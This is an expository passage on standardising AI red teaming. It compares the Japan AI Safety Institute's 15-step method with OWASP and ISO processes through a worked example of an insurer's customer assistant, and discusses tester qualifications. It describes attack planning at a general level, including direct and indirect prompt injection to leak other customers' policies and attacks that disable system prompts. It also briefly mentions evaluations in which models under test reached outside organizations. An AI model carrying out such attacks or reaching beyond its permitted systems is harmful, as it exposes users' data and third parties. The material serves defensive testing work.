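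But a chatbot can do harm when nobody is attacking it. For example, a customer asks what happens if she misses a payment, and the chatbot invents a grace period, so she pays late and owes a fee. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP's guide recommends that testers consider the affected user's perspective as well as the adversary's. ETRI's example of incorrect information also supports considering harm to ordinary users.

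Testing such cases is still red teaming rather than quality testing, because the tester can be adversarial even when the imagined user is not. She searches for the innocent question most likely to produce an expensive false answer. Including these cases does change the prompts and probably the team. An attacker may type gibberish if it works, but a test of ordinary use needs messages that customers would plausibly send. The bank's call-centre staff may know those better than a security specialist does.

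### Whether the team must be independent

CISA's officials make independence part of the definition but don't argue for it, since their post is mainly about why AI testing belongs under software testing. The executive order envisaged testers working with developers, and the Japan AI Safety Institute lets an organization use its own staff or a third party.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* sets out several criticisms of in-house teams. They may lack sufficient blinding, favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would name, and not be diverse enough. Insufficient blinding presumably means they know too much about the system or the results their employer expects. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red teaming events to examine who gets to define problematic behaviour.

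In-house teams have advantages too. They can start before the company is willing to show the product to outsiders, they know how its parts fit together, and they can repeat a test after every change. If only third-party work counted as red teaming, an identical test would need a different name when an employee ran it.

It therefore seems better to define red teaming by what the testers do, and to require a separate statement of who employed them and who chose the harms to test for. An outside firm that works through the bank's own list is independent in one sense, but it won't look for harms the bank failed to imagine.

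### Can a scope clause preserve critical thinking?

Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams test finished models instead of questioning the whole project, so they would probably find most of these choices too narrow. They think a red team should work with the developers to ask what the organization did, or neglected to do, that could make the product fail in real use, rather than treat the work as a contest to break the system in as many clever ways as possible.

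They propose red teaming at two levels. Micro-level red teaming looks for the model's limits, unexpected capabilities and inherent risks. Macro-level red teaming follows the whole system through seven stages, from inception and design to maintenance and retirement. At inception, the bank's red team would ask whether the chatbot is needed, how criminals might use it and what the bank must never allow it to do. At retirement, the team would examine what happens to the stored conversations and whether customers can move safely to a replacement.

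Work at each of the two levels should draw on findings from the other. If the fraud department knows that criminals mostly target password resets, the model's testers can start there. If the testers find that the chatbot accepts any user's claim to be a branch manager, the bank may need to reconsider which accounts the chatbot can access.

The best argument for this wider view is that some harms don't show up in any single conversation. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish immediate outputs, such as a biased answer, from longer-term consequences, such as changes in how people behave. For example, customers might stop reading their contracts because the chatbot summarizes them, and a tester could have a hundred good conversations with the chatbot without noticing this change.

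If red teaming covers every critical discussion from the first proposal to the final shutdown, a buyer learns very little from hearing that a product went through it. Majumdar and colleagues also endorse CISA's view of red teaming as a subset of TEVV, which is hard to reconcile with their questions about inception, when there is nothing yet to test. They argue from history and systems theory, and do not compare projects with and without macro-level red teaming. They acknowledge that their proposal requires organizational change and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

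TS 42119-7 could accommodate part of their proposal, since its scope already covers the life cycle of an AI system. The drafters could go further and require a red team to examine the decision to use AI before development begins, record its objections and obtain a reply from management. But a team could comply by recording only mild objections that management could easily answer.

The clause would also fail in an ordinary case. A bank hires a testing firm a month before launching a chatbot, when the bank has already signed the contracts and announced the product. The firm could do excellent work on the finished chatbot, but it would either be unable to claim conformity or have to write objections to a decision that nobody intends to reopen.

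A more modest clause would require the team to state at which stages it did red teaming and which parts of the system nobody examined. OWASP already asks for something similar when teams test agents: they must report the categories of threat they did not test. This would answer the complaint about narrow scope fairly well, because a director could no longer mistake a test of the model for a review of the whole project. The clause wouldn't make anyone question the project itself. For that, the bank's management would still have to invite the red team in before deciding on the project.

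## Planning and running an exercise step by step

In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute divides a red teaming exercise into 15 steps. In Steps 1 to 5 the organization prepares, in Steps 6 to 10 the testers plan and carry out attacks, and in Steps 11 to 15 the organization reports the results and fixes what it can. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 to include lessons from an exercise on a language-model system that searches documents before it answers.

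Suppose an insurer has built such a system for customer service. Customers log in and ask what their insurance covers, and the assistant searches the company's policy documents and writes a reply. It can also email a customer a copy of their policy. The insurer wants to red-team the assistant before launch.

### The 15 steps beside two other methods

According to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, the manual that OWASP added in 2026 has an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases on 1 July, when version 1.0 was open for public comment, so OWASP may still change the phases.

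ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 sets out the test processes in the 29119 software testing series. Some professional testers oppose the whole series, but ISO/IEC plans to align the methods in TS 42119-7 with it. Until the draft of TS 42119-7 is public, 29119-2 is the best available indication of how the drafters will arrange the steps.

| Japanese guide | Nearest process in 29119-2 | Nearest phase in OWASP's manual, per NeuralTrust |
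|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Decide to start; find budget, people and contractors | Planning | Planning and scoping |
| 3. Write the plan | Planning | Planning and scoping; reconnaissance; surface mapping |
| 4. Prepare the environment | Environment set-up | No separate phase |
| 5. Agree on escalation and stopping | Planning; monitoring and control | Planning and scoping, which includes rules of engagement |
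| 6. Develop risk scenarios | Planning, which includes risk analysis | Surface mapping |
| 7. Develop attack scenarios | Test design and implementation | Surface mapping, which ends in a test plan |
| 8. Carry out the attacks | Test design and implementation; execution | Exploitation; persistence and escalation |
| 9. Keep records | Execution | No separate phase |
| 10. Close accounts and restore settings | Completion | No separate phase |
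| 11–13. Analyse and report | Incident reporting; completion | Post-exploitation and impact; evaluation and reporting |
| 14–15. Repair and follow up | No equivalent, apart from retesting | Post-engagement and remediation |

These matches are approximate, and some differences would change what a team does. In OWASP's reconnaissance phase, testers work out from the outside how a system is built, for example by inferring which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. Under the Japanese guide, the developers hand over their diagrams. That saves the insurer time, but it won't show how much a stranger could discover. The insurer could have one tester start without the diagrams and receive them after two days.

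OWASP's manual also has a phase for attacks that last longer than one conversation, such as those that corrupt an agent's memory. The Japanese guide has no separate step for them. If the insurer later lets its assistant remember earlier chats, the team should add such attacks to its plan.

In 29119-2, the monitoring and control process runs alongside the testing. The Japanese guide has no matching step, although its Step 5 depends on somebody noticing that things have gone wrong. The insurer should therefore name a person to watch the exercise each day, with the authority to halt it.

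The methods also differ in when the team assesses risk. OWASP's security testing page gives another sequence, in which risk assessment follows the attacks. The Japanese institute has the team score risks before any attack, to decide what to test, and suggests using the same scale again in the final report. The Japanese order makes more sense for a team with little time, if the team is willing to revise its early scores.

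### Deciding to start and finding the people (Steps 1 and 2)

In Step 1, the manager responsible for the AI system, or the security or IT department, writes a proposal and senior management decides on it. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the proposal should include the purpose of the exercise, the threats, the target system, the schedule, the cost and the make-up of the team.

The first exercise should normally come before release. The institute also wants testers to analyse risks while the developers are still planning the system, when changes are easier to make. After release, the organization should repeat the exercise periodically or when something important changes, such as the model's parameters, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the system's defences. The insurer has to judge which changes are important. For example, giving the assistant access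 to claims files would be an important change, but rewording its greeting probably wouldn't be.

A weak proposal often has a date and a price but no question for the exercise to answer. The insurer's managers might approve "red teaming of the assistant" for the week before launch. If the testers then find that customers can read each other's policies, the company must choose between delaying the launch and releasing a product it knows to be unsafe. The institute advises leaving enough time for repairs.

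In Step 2, the system's manager finds the budget, tools and people. The team needs at least one person to plan and carry out the attacks and one expert on the AI system or the business it serves. If the insurer hires an outside firm, the institute suggests a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, bans subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also suggests a clause on liability for problems during the exercise.

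The guide sets no minimum budget or number of hours. A shortage may become obvious only halfway through, when testers drop planned attacks because they have run out of time or model queries.

### Writing the plan (Step 3)

The team starts with diagrams of how information moves through the system. It then finds out where each component comes from. The insurer rents its language model from another company and reaches it over the internet, but its own engineers built the document search and the filters.

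These origins largely determine how closely the team can examine each part. In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the inside of the system. In white-box testing, they have its design and settings, and in grey-box testing they have some of this information. The insurer can usually do only black-box testing on the rented model, but its testers can read the code for the search and the filters.

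The institute then asks about three sides of the model's use:

- **Output.** The team finds out where the model's answers go. A reply that another program executes as a command is more dangerous than one that a customer only reads. The insurer's assistant mostly produces text for customers, but it can also trigger an email.
- **Reference sources.** The team finds out what the model reads. The insurer's assistant reads policy documents, which contain personal information.
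- **The model itself.** The team finds out how the model learned and whether it is still learning. The insurer doesn't use customers' chats for training, so an attacker can't corrupt the model that way.

The team also records the existing defences, the system prompt, any limits on the number of queries and the permissions of each plug-in. A plug-in with more permissions than it needs can turn a small flaw into a serious one.

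Finally, the team decides how much proof it needs. It can show that an attack might work, collect evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. The insurer's testers want to carry out any attack on customers' privacy, using invented customers. For attacks that overload the service, they will only review the design, because flooding the rented model with queries could affect the supplier's other clients.

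The insurer's scope statement might look like this:

> The team will test release 3.2 of the customer assistant in the staging environment, through the web chat that customers will use. It will examine the document search, the filters, the email function and the system prompt, and will test the language model only through the supplier's interface. It will not test the supplier's servers, the payment system or the staff intranet. It will look for disclosure of another customer's information, false statements about cover, and unequal answers to customers with similar policies. All customers and policies used in the tests are invented. Testing will run from 2 to 20 November.

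The guide states firmly that the scope should cover the whole system, not just the model, but the team decides where the system's boundary lies. Some of the insurer's choices about that boundary are debatable. For example, its scope statement excludes the intranet of the staff who read the assistant's transcripts, although a fraudster who can't fool the assistant might write to those staff instead.

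The easiest way to spot a poor plan is to compare it with the diagram. If the insurer's plan described only prompts to the model, the exercise could finish on time without anyone testing the search, where most of the personal information is.

### Preparing the environment (Step 4)

The team can test the live service, a staging environment (a copy for trials under similar conditions) or the developers' own environment. The live service gives the most realistic results, but an exercise may slow it down for customers and set off its alarms. If the system learns from its users, the attacks could make it permanently worse, so the institute advises teams to discuss beforehand how fully they could restore the system.

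The insurer chooses staging, which protects its customers but may produce misleading results. If the developers had switched off the output filter in staging because it got in their way, the testers would report leaks that the filter would stop in the live service. Staging can also hide flaws. If it holds 200 tidy, invented policies and the live service will hold thousands of old scanned ones, the testers may never see the search confuse two customers with similar names.

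The institute warns that results may differ between environments, but it doesn't ask for a record of the differences. A standard could easily require one. The developers would list each way staging differs from the live system, and the team would state which findings might change as a result. An assessor could check the list against the two configurations. Without the list, the problem usually emerges late, when the developers reply to a serious finding by saying that it can't happen in the real product.

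The testers may need addresses, accounts, access keys and logs, and they have to comply with outside suppliers' terms. The insurer should check that its contract for the rented model permits adversarial prompts and find out whether the supplier will share its logs.

Testing can set off many alarms, so the institute lets the team ask for temporary changes, such as excluding its activity from monitoring. But the institute also wants the later report to state whether the operators could detect a successful attack. The team can't find that out if the insurer silences every alarm for three weeks. The insurer could instead silence alarms during the automated tests and turn them back on for the manual attacks.

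The team also tells the organizations whose systems the attacks may affect what it will do and when.

### Agreeing when to stop (Step 5)

Before the first attack, the team confirms whom to contact if something goes wrong. It can use the organization's existing procedure for security incidents. The team also agrees on the likely damage, how far it could spread, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and how to repair any harm. The institute reminds teams that a real attack may occur during the exercise, when staff could mistake it for part of the test.

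The guide leaves the criteria themselves to the team. The insurer's might be:

> The team will stop all testing immediately if a real customer's information appears, if the assistant or a testing tool contacts a system not on the agreed list, if the live service slows down, or if anyone sees an attack the team did not launch. The tester will call the exercise lead, who will inform the security department. Testing may restart only when the exercise lead and the head of security agree in writing.

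Without such a rule, a conscientious tester can do a lot of harm. Suppose she finds a real customer's medical history in a reply at eleven at night. She doesn't know whom to call, and more examples would make her report more convincing, so she retrieves 40 more. If the insurer had written down its rule, she would have stopped after the first.

The insurer also has to decide when the team has looked long enough. The guide gives no rule for this, and in practice the schedule and budget determine when testing stops. The institute warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in the exercise fails, because the team has limited time and resources. The insurer could at least require the team to record which lines of attack it was still pursuing on the last day.

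The team shouldn't wait for the report to pass on an urgent flaw. The institute wants the team to agree in advance on how to get such a finding to the people who need it.

### Rules of engagement and tests that reach outsiders

Security testers call the agreed limits of an exercise its rules of engagement. These cover the targets, permitted methods, stopping conditions and contacts. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual covers them in its first phase. The Japanese guide spreads them across Steps 2 to 5.

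In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let models under test reach real organizations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed such cases on 30 July. An organization outside a test has not agreed to take part, and its staff may reasonably treat the contact as a real attack.

The Japanese guide is voluntary and is meant more for ordinary products than for evaluations of this kind. Its Step 5 clause on stopping would have applied most directly. Contact with an outside organization is clearly unexpected behaviour and a good reason to stop, but the clause only helps if somebody is watching the traffic. The Step 3 clause on determining the scope would also have applied, since it calls for consulting the relevant parties about possible damage. The Step 4 duty to notify affected organizations would have helped little, because a team can't warn an organization that it doesn't expect to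 reach.

None of these clauses requires the team to check beforehand that the system under test can't reach anything outside the exercise. The guide is mainly about people attacking a product, so most of its precautions protect the product and its users. A model that can browse the web or run commands may harm others, and an AI agent that the testers use as an attacker may too. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests using such agents to supplement manual work and notes that operating them takes skill, but its advice on agents sets no limits on which systems they may contact.

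A standard could include the requirement that, before testing starts, the team *shall* try to reach an address outside the agreed list from the test environment and *shall* record that the attempt failed. This is a better safeguard than a written prohibition, because people running a misconfigured test may believe they have sealed it. The check would only be valid for the configuration tested, so the team would have to repeat it after every change. The team should also have an automatic block and an alarm in case somebody makes an unannounced change.

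The insurer's email function poses a milder version of this problem. Its testers will try to make the assistant send one customer's policy to another. If staging still uses the company's real mail server, a successful attack could send a strange document to a member of the public. The engineers should direct all mail from staging to a mailbox the team controls, and the testers should first send a harmless message to check that it arrives there.

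### Developing risk scenarios (Step 6)

A risk scenario describes a possible harm, where in the system it could arise and whom it would affect. The institute wants the scenarios to address seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. A team can give some of these less weight, such as privacy when the system handles no personal information.

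The team first traces how information flows between the model and the other components. It then lists the information that needs protection and decides how much each of the seven concerns matters. People with different expertise then meet to develop the scenarios. The person planning the attacks points out weak spots. Data scientists and IT staff judge whether an attack could work and what it would do to the system. Finally, the system's manager, experts on the business and risk managers consider the consequences for the company and its users.

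The insurer's most important scenario might read:

> The assistant's search can open every policy document, but a customer is entitled to see only their own. A customer could receive an answer drawn from another person's policy, including health details from that person's application. The other person could suffer distress or discrimination. The insurer would have to handle a data breach and could lose customers.

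The Japan AI Safety Institute's explanatory document gives a simple scoring method. The team rates the attack's feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 and adds the two numbers. A total of 5 or 6 is a high risk, 3 or 4 is medium and 2 is low. Feasibility is high if an attacker needs no special knowledge, and impact is high if confidential information leaks directly. If a customer could cause the insurer's leak just by asking questions, the scenario would score 3 + 3 = 6.

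The institute presents this as one possible method. The numbers can make the ratings look more exact than they are, because the team has to guess how difficult an attack is before anyone has tried it. A cautious team could also test a few low-scoring scenarios to check its guesses.

The institute also lists seven sample scenarios for a chatbot that searches a company's documents. They include harmful replies, false information planted in the document store, an overloaded service and an administrator who uploads a confidential file by mistake. Such a list is a useful starting point, but a busy team might use it unchanged.

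Sample scenario R-5 shows why that would be a mistake. In it, a user reads documents they have no right to see, because permission to use the chatbot doesn't match permission to open the documents. This is essentially the insurer's main risk. The sample spreadsheet rates its impact as high but its feasibility as low, because the environment did not manage access rights, and it defers the scenario. By the institute's own arithmetic, the total would be 3 + 1 = 4, a medium risk, but the spreadsheet lists it as "medium to low". These choices may have been sensible for the sample system, but an insurer that copied the ratings along with the list would leave out the test it most needs.

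A copied list usually contains signs of where it came from. It may include scenarios about features the product lacks, such as running commands on a server, and omit features it has, such as the insurer's email function. An assessor can check this without being an expert attacker, by asking the team to point to the component on the system diagram where each scenario could happen. The assessor will find it much harder to verify whether the team has thought of the right harms.

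### Turning a risk into an attack (Step 7)

A risk scenario describes a harm the team is worried about, but a tester couldn't start work from it. An attack scenario is a plan for trying to cause that harm. It specifies the environment, the point of access and the combination of methods from an attacker's point of view.

The team first looks at where each component came from to see which kinds of testing are possible. It then chooses an environment for each component and lists the points at which an attacker could get in. An outsider might use the public website, while an employee or contractor could work from inside the office. The team writes the attack after completing these steps.

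The Japan AI Safety Institute divides an attack on a language-model system into three parts, in the order an attacker would meet the defences. First, the attacker has to get harmful input past the checks in front of the model, or plant it in something the model will read. The model then has to produce harmful output. Finally, that output has to get past any checks on the way out and do some damage. This division is useful because one defence can stop a test attack even when the others are weak.

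For the insurer, it could produce the following plan:

> The attacker is a logged-in customer with no inside knowledge, who uses the web chat in staging. The target is a second invented customer's policy, which contains a detail found nowhere else. The team will first check whether the document store holds more personal information than the assistant needs. It will then test whether direct prompt injection can get past the input filter and make the assistant use the second customer's policy. Finally, it will test whether the output filter lets the details through. The attack succeeds if the unique detail appears in a reply or an email. If the search retrieves the document but the assistant doesn't reveal it, the team will record a partial success.

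The unique detail makes it easier to decide whether a test has passed or failed. If the assistant told the attacker that a policy covered water damage, nobody could be sure whose policy it had read. If it mentioned a rare musical instrument that appears only in the second customer's policy, it would clearly have read that one. Tests for harms such as unfair treatment rarely give such clear results.

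A single risk scenario can lead to several attack scenarios. The insurer's team could write another in which the attacker hides instructions in a document that the assistant later reads (indirect prompt injection). It could write a third about a call-centre employee who knows how the search works. The team has to judge which attackers are realistic, and the guide suggests drawing on reported attacks, real incidents and commonly overlooked defences.

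The team then ranks the attack scenarios according to the time and money available and checks for ethical, legal and social objections. If it rejects a high-risk attack because of such objections, it should still report the scenario, so that the risk is on record even though nobody could test it safely.

An attack scenario can be too vague or too detailed. "Try to obtain other customers' data" only repeats the risk, and two testers would interpret it very differently. A plan that scripts every message is too detailed, because a tester who follows it may ignore an odd reply that deserves a closer look. The insurer's plan is meant to avoid both problems by specifying the attacker, the target and what counts as success, while leaving the messages to the tester.

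### Single prompts, procedures and the whole system (Step 8)

The institute uses the term "attack signatures" for the specific inputs that testers try. Different attack scenarios often need the same signatures. For example, an attacker who wants harmful text and an attacker who wants to damage a server may both begin by trying to disable the system prompt. Working through the scenarios one at a time would repeat a lot of work, so the guide divides this step into three parts.

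In Step 8-1, the team tests individual prompts without regard to any particular scenario. It gathers a wide range of known attacks from research papers, blogs and other sources and finds out which types work on this model. The guide groups direct attacks into two broad categories: instructions that conflict with the model's safeguards, and requests put into a form that the safeguards don't recognize. Automated tools are useful at this stage because they can run through a large database of attacks quickly and repeat the tests exactly.

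The tools also produce many false positives, reporting that an attack succeeded when it didn't. The insurer's tool might flag 60 replies, and an expert might find that only nine contain anything the assistant should have withheld. The institute therefore treats the tool's results as candidates for an expert to verify by hand. Some attacks, such as those that develop over several messages, may also need manual testing because the tools don't yet support them.

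In Step 8-2, the team adapts what worked to its own scenarios. It works backwards from the harm, asking what output would cause it and what input might produce that output. It then writes a procedure with the inputs, settings and order of events, so that somebody else could repeat the attack. The procedure can include actions other than writing prompts, such as altering a document the assistant will search.

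The guide depends most on its users at this step. The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges that there is no fixed procedure for modifying the inputs. A standard can require a written attack procedure and specify its contents, but an assessor who reads it may not know whether a better tester would have written a more dangerous one.

In Step 8-3, the testers carry out the procedures on the whole system and check whether the harmful output causes harm after passing through every other component. The institute describes the prepared inputs as only a starting point. Testers change them in response to what they see, and the institute expects them to modify scenarios or add new ones when they discover something.

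For example, the insurer's testers might find that the input filter stops most of their prepared attacks. Then one tester, while checking an ordinary question about joint insurance, notices that the assistant mentions an excess of £350, although the excess on her test policy is £200. She stops trying to defeat the filter and asks more ordinary questions about joint policies. She finds that the search sometimes returns the policy of a customer with a similar name. This can happen without an attacker, so the input filter has nothing suspicious to block. She writes up the problem as a new attack scenario, and the team drops a less promising one to make time for it.

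Because the model's replies vary, the institute recommends trying the same attack several times and deciding in advance how many attempts to make and what counts as a success. It doesn't recommend a specific number of attempts.

Testers can also use an AI agent that writes its own attacks once it has an objective and a strategy. According to the institute, these agents sometimes find routes that experts would not have considered. An agent could try hundreds of questions about joint policies overnight, but nobody would have thought to give it that objective until the tester noticed the wrong excess.

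The most common shortcut would probably be to stop after Step 8-1, because it takes little effort and produces many results. The insurer would receive a report on thousands of prompts, with a percentage for each category. If the report doesn't cover whether one customer can read another's policy, the team has tested only the model, not the assistant.

### Keeping records and closing the exercise (Steps 9 and 10)

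The team keeps records throughout testing so that it can write the report and later repeat an attack to see whether a fix has worked. For automated tests, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends keeping every log the tool can produce. For manual tests, it suggests routing traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that captures each attack as it passes. When an attack succeeds, the tester should also take a screenshot and save any traces that show how far the damage extends.

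The insurer's team decides to keep the following for each attempt:

- the date, time and tester
- the test account and the attack scenario
- the release of the assistant, the version of the model (if the supplier discloses it) and the system prompt
- the state of each filter
- the full input and reply, including earlier messages in the conversation
- the documents that the search retrieved
- the tester's verdict and the reason for it
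- any change of plan and what prompted it

The institute asks for records "without excess or deficiency", which leaves the team to decide how much to record. The list of retrieved documents is easy to overlook, but without it the insurer couldn't tell whether the assistant had read the wrong policy or invented the £350. The last item matters for exploratory work because it shows why the tester abandoned her planned attacks and helps an assessor judge whether that was a good decision.

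Poor records often go unnoticed until somebody needs them. Three weeks after the exercise, an engineer might try to reproduce the leak with only a screenshot of the final reply. If she can't, she won't know whether a colleague has fixed the flaw, the supplier has changed the model or the tester was lucky. Complete records are also a risk because they contain working attacks. The institute wants teams to protect them under the organization's rules for confidential information and to keep them for a specified period.

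In Step 10, the team tells the system's manager and the IT and security departments that the attacks have finished. It asks them to suspend or delete the temporary accounts and to restore any defences they relaxed for the exercise. If they don't, an account that doesn't trigger alarms may remain open for months, and a real attacker could use it. These provisions are among the easiest in the guide to turn into requirements, because an assessor can look for the accounts and compare the settings.

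The institute's list for Step 10 doesn't mention the material that testers leave in the system. The insurer also has to remove the invented policies and any documents the team altered. If an engineer later copied the staging document store into the live service, the assistant could start using the invented policies to answer real customers.

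## Qualifying the testers and checking the provider

The insurer's team found its most serious flaw because one tester noticed an excess of £350 where she expected £200. Another tester with the same plan and three weeks might have missed it. A standard for red teaming therefore has to cover the testers as well as the procedure, and a client has to judge them before seeing any results. The most reliable approach at present is probably to watch the testers attack an unfamiliar system, check that the team as a whole has expertise in the necessary fields, and protect the team's freedom to report what it finds.

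### Four ways to state competence

A standard could ask for credentials, such as a degree, a professional certificate or years of security experience. An assessor can check these in minutes, and some schemes for testing banks already rely on accredited testers. But an experienced penetration tester may never have attacked a language model, and a two-year-old certificate may cover attacks that current models resist. Requiring credentials would also exclude useful testers, such as a call-centre worker who has answered hundreds of questions about joint policies but probably has no AI certificate.

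The standard could instead require testers to demonstrate their skill. An examiner might plant ten flaws in a copy of a chatbot and give each candidate two days to find them. This test is much closer to the real work than a written exam, and the examiner can score it by counting the flaws found. But she can only plant flaws that somebody has already thought of, so a candidate could find all ten and still be poor at noticing unexpected ones. She would also need new flaws regularly, because candidates talk to each other.

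A standard can require a mix of expertise across the team, so that no one person has to know everything. For the insurer, it might call for somebody who can attack language models and somebody who understands insurance. An assessor can easily check that someone is named for each role, but will find it harder to tell whether the insurance specialist helped shape the tests or only attended one meeting.

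Past results are closest to what the client wants to know, but they depend heavily on what the team tested. A team that examined ten carelessly built products will have a longer list of serious flaws than an equally good team that examined ten carefully built ones. Most results are also confidential, so a provider can choose which successes to describe. If a standard rewarded the number of findings, testers would have a reason to report one flaw in several slightly different forms.

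### What NIST and the Japanese guide ask for

In AI 600-1, NIST says the quality of red teaming results is "related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself". It does not specify how strong the relationship is or which background matters most. It says that, for the best results, teams should show expertise in the field where people will use the system and awareness of the social and cultural setting. It adds that teams with varied demographics and disciplines can help find flaws in the different contexts where people will use the system.

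NIST then describes four kinds of team. Members of the public bring their own experience and can be more effective in large groups. Specialists bring knowledge of a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. Where specialists are scarce, a combined team can have members of the public write prompts and specialists correct or verify them. The fourth kind pairs people with an AI system, which may cost less than using people alone. NIST expects human-led and AI-led testing to suit different types of harm, so it doesn't rank the four.

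A client can use this passage to decide whom to invite, but it is of little use to an assessor, because two assessors could easily disagree about whether a team had shown enough cultural awareness.

In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute assigns responsibilities more precisely. It wants the red team to have a leader in addition to the attack planner and the expert from Step 2. The manager responsible for the system works closely with the team but is not a member.

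| Role | What the person brings | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack planner and conductor | Knowledge of attacks, real cases and defences; technical skill; ability to communicate; ethical conduct; independence from the system's manager | Identifies weak points, develops scenarios, carries out attacks and reports the results |
| AI system expert | Knowledge of the relevant field, or of data and models | Helps to develop risk scenarios and prepare the final report |
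| Development and provision manager | Knowledge of the system's design and actual use | Supplies information and a test environment, manages the schedule and carries out repairs |

The guide requires the attack planner to have a "high level of expertise" but gives no test for it. It identifies the experts by profession. For example, a team testing a healthcare system might consult doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. An assessor could check a doctor's registration, but registration wouldn't show that the doctor can predict how a frightened patient will interpret a chatbot's answer.

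The attack planner must be independent of the system's manager, but the same manager allocates the budget, chooses any outside firm and worries about the release date, which could weaken that independence. The institute recognizes part of the problem, since it wants the manager to help settle the scope and duration without compromising the planner's independence. A standard could go further and have another department, such as risk management, appoint the team and receive its report.

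### How security standards state knowledge and skills

Security evaluators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Laboratories use the ISO/IEC 15408 series (the Common Criteria) to evaluate the security of IT products. Their evaluators run some predefined tests and design others for each product. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 19896-3, 2025) sets out what those evaluators must know and be able to do. Its reasoning is that when people devise their own tests, comparable and repeatable results depend on their competence. This applies even more to red teamers, who devise most of their tests.

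ISO/IEC 19896-3 divides competence into knowledge and skills. An evaluator needs to know the 15408 standards, the principles of assurance, information security and the technology under evaluation. The skills include planning, designing and running security tests, and understanding how a product's components interact. An annex gives examples for different types of technology. The 2025 edition also adds requirements for reviewers, who check evaluators' work. AI red teaming could use a similar role, because a second person would often have to confirm a tester's judgment that a reply was harmful.

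The series has a matching document for people who test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and protect keys. ISO/IEC 19896-2, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, came out in January 2026 and sets the minimum knowledge and skills these testers need. Part 1 of the series provides the common framework, with three levels of competence and ways to measure and record each person's knowledge and skills.

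The 2018 edition of Part 1 also treated experience, education and effectiveness as elements of competence. The committee removed all three in November 2025. ISO/IEC's *Sécurité de l'information, cybersécurité et protection de la vie privée* (2025), the French text of the new edition, attributes the change to comments from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. A laboratory using the series now has to establish what an evaluator knows and can do, regardless of whether she learned it at university or on the job. That would suit AI red teaming, because the field is too young for many people to have long experience.

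Neither Part 2 nor Part 3 sets requirements for AI red teamers, since each covers evaluation under particular security standards. TS 42119-7, or a later document, could still use the same structure. At level 1, a tester might repeat known attacks under supervision and record them properly. At level 2, she might write an attack scenario and adapt it sensibly after an unexpected reply. At level 3, she might plan an exercise on an unfamiliar system and decide which leads to drop. An examiner could observe each of these in a practical test, although scoring the last would take considerable judgment.

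The main difficulty is that AI red teamers don't yet have a settled body of standards to be examined on, as 15408 evaluators do. A list of required attack knowledge would also go out of date quickly, so it would fit better in an annex that the committee could revise often than among the main requirements.

A training company can sell individuals a certificate in AI red teaming without following any international standard. ISO/IEC 17024 covers how a body that certifies people should run its examinations and renew its certificates, but it doesn't specify what an AI red teamer should know. A client shown such a certificate should find out whether candidates attacked a working system or answered multiple-choice questions, when the examiners last changed the test, and whether the certificate expires.

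### Who does the work now

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China about their daily work, two of them in pilot interviews. Of the 15 in the main study, six worked inside technology companies, two worked for outside red teaming firms, two worked on government projects, and five were university researchers. More than half of the 15 had less than a year's experience of red teaming and nobody had more than four years, so a standard that required five years would have excluded them all.

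The red teams often had low status. One government project assigned six junior red teamers to test a system that 17 senior engineers were defending. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Red teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release.

In one case, testers working on weather-prediction software got into the system behind the AI, paused the sensors that fed it, and generated false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might make good promotional material for social media, then angrily ordered the testers to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The testers were evidently skilled enough to find a serious problem, but requiring them to be skilled would not have helped them get it fixed.

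Having an expert or several testers on a team could also add less than expected. In two cases, keyword lists had already determined most of what the testers would look for. A specialist in risk and crisis management who joined the testing of a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords. His task was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot reproduced any of them. At a social media company, four testers each monitored their own set of keywords, and one of them told Ren and colleagues that their discussions didn't go beyond those sets.

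Knowing a field is also different from knowing the people who use a product. One company invited psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. The psychologists knew the standard psychological questionnaires but not how generative AI works, and users became confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot asked the questions. Users also lost patience, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

Some of the work is distressing, particularly when testers view violent or sexual images. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. At one of them, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is unfair to the women, and it presumably harms the results if experienced testers leave or avoid the worst material. A standard could require the provider to offer support, limit exposure and let testers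 refuse such work without penalty, and an assessor could check all of these.

Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal recommendations, and relied on what those participants told them. They didn't measure how many flaws each team missed, so the study can't establish that junior teams perform worse. Conditions in other countries may also differ. The study is still good evidence that a provider could meet a sensible list of qualifications and then prevent its testers from using their skills.

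### Do public volunteers find different things?

A client could recruit widely instead of hiring a few professionals. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three public exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. The first was part of NIST's pilot for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, invent travel information or reveal the plots of films and television series.

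The organizers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference in October 2024. The testers split into two teams and tested products from four companies, including a video generator and software that answered questions about documents. In the third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

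Picking the top scorers is a practical way to select people by demonstrated skill, and it gave people without credentials a chance. The paper gives no scores from the second exercise, so readers can't tell how well the selection worked. Someone who is good at tricking a television guide into revealing an ending may not be good at attacking office software.

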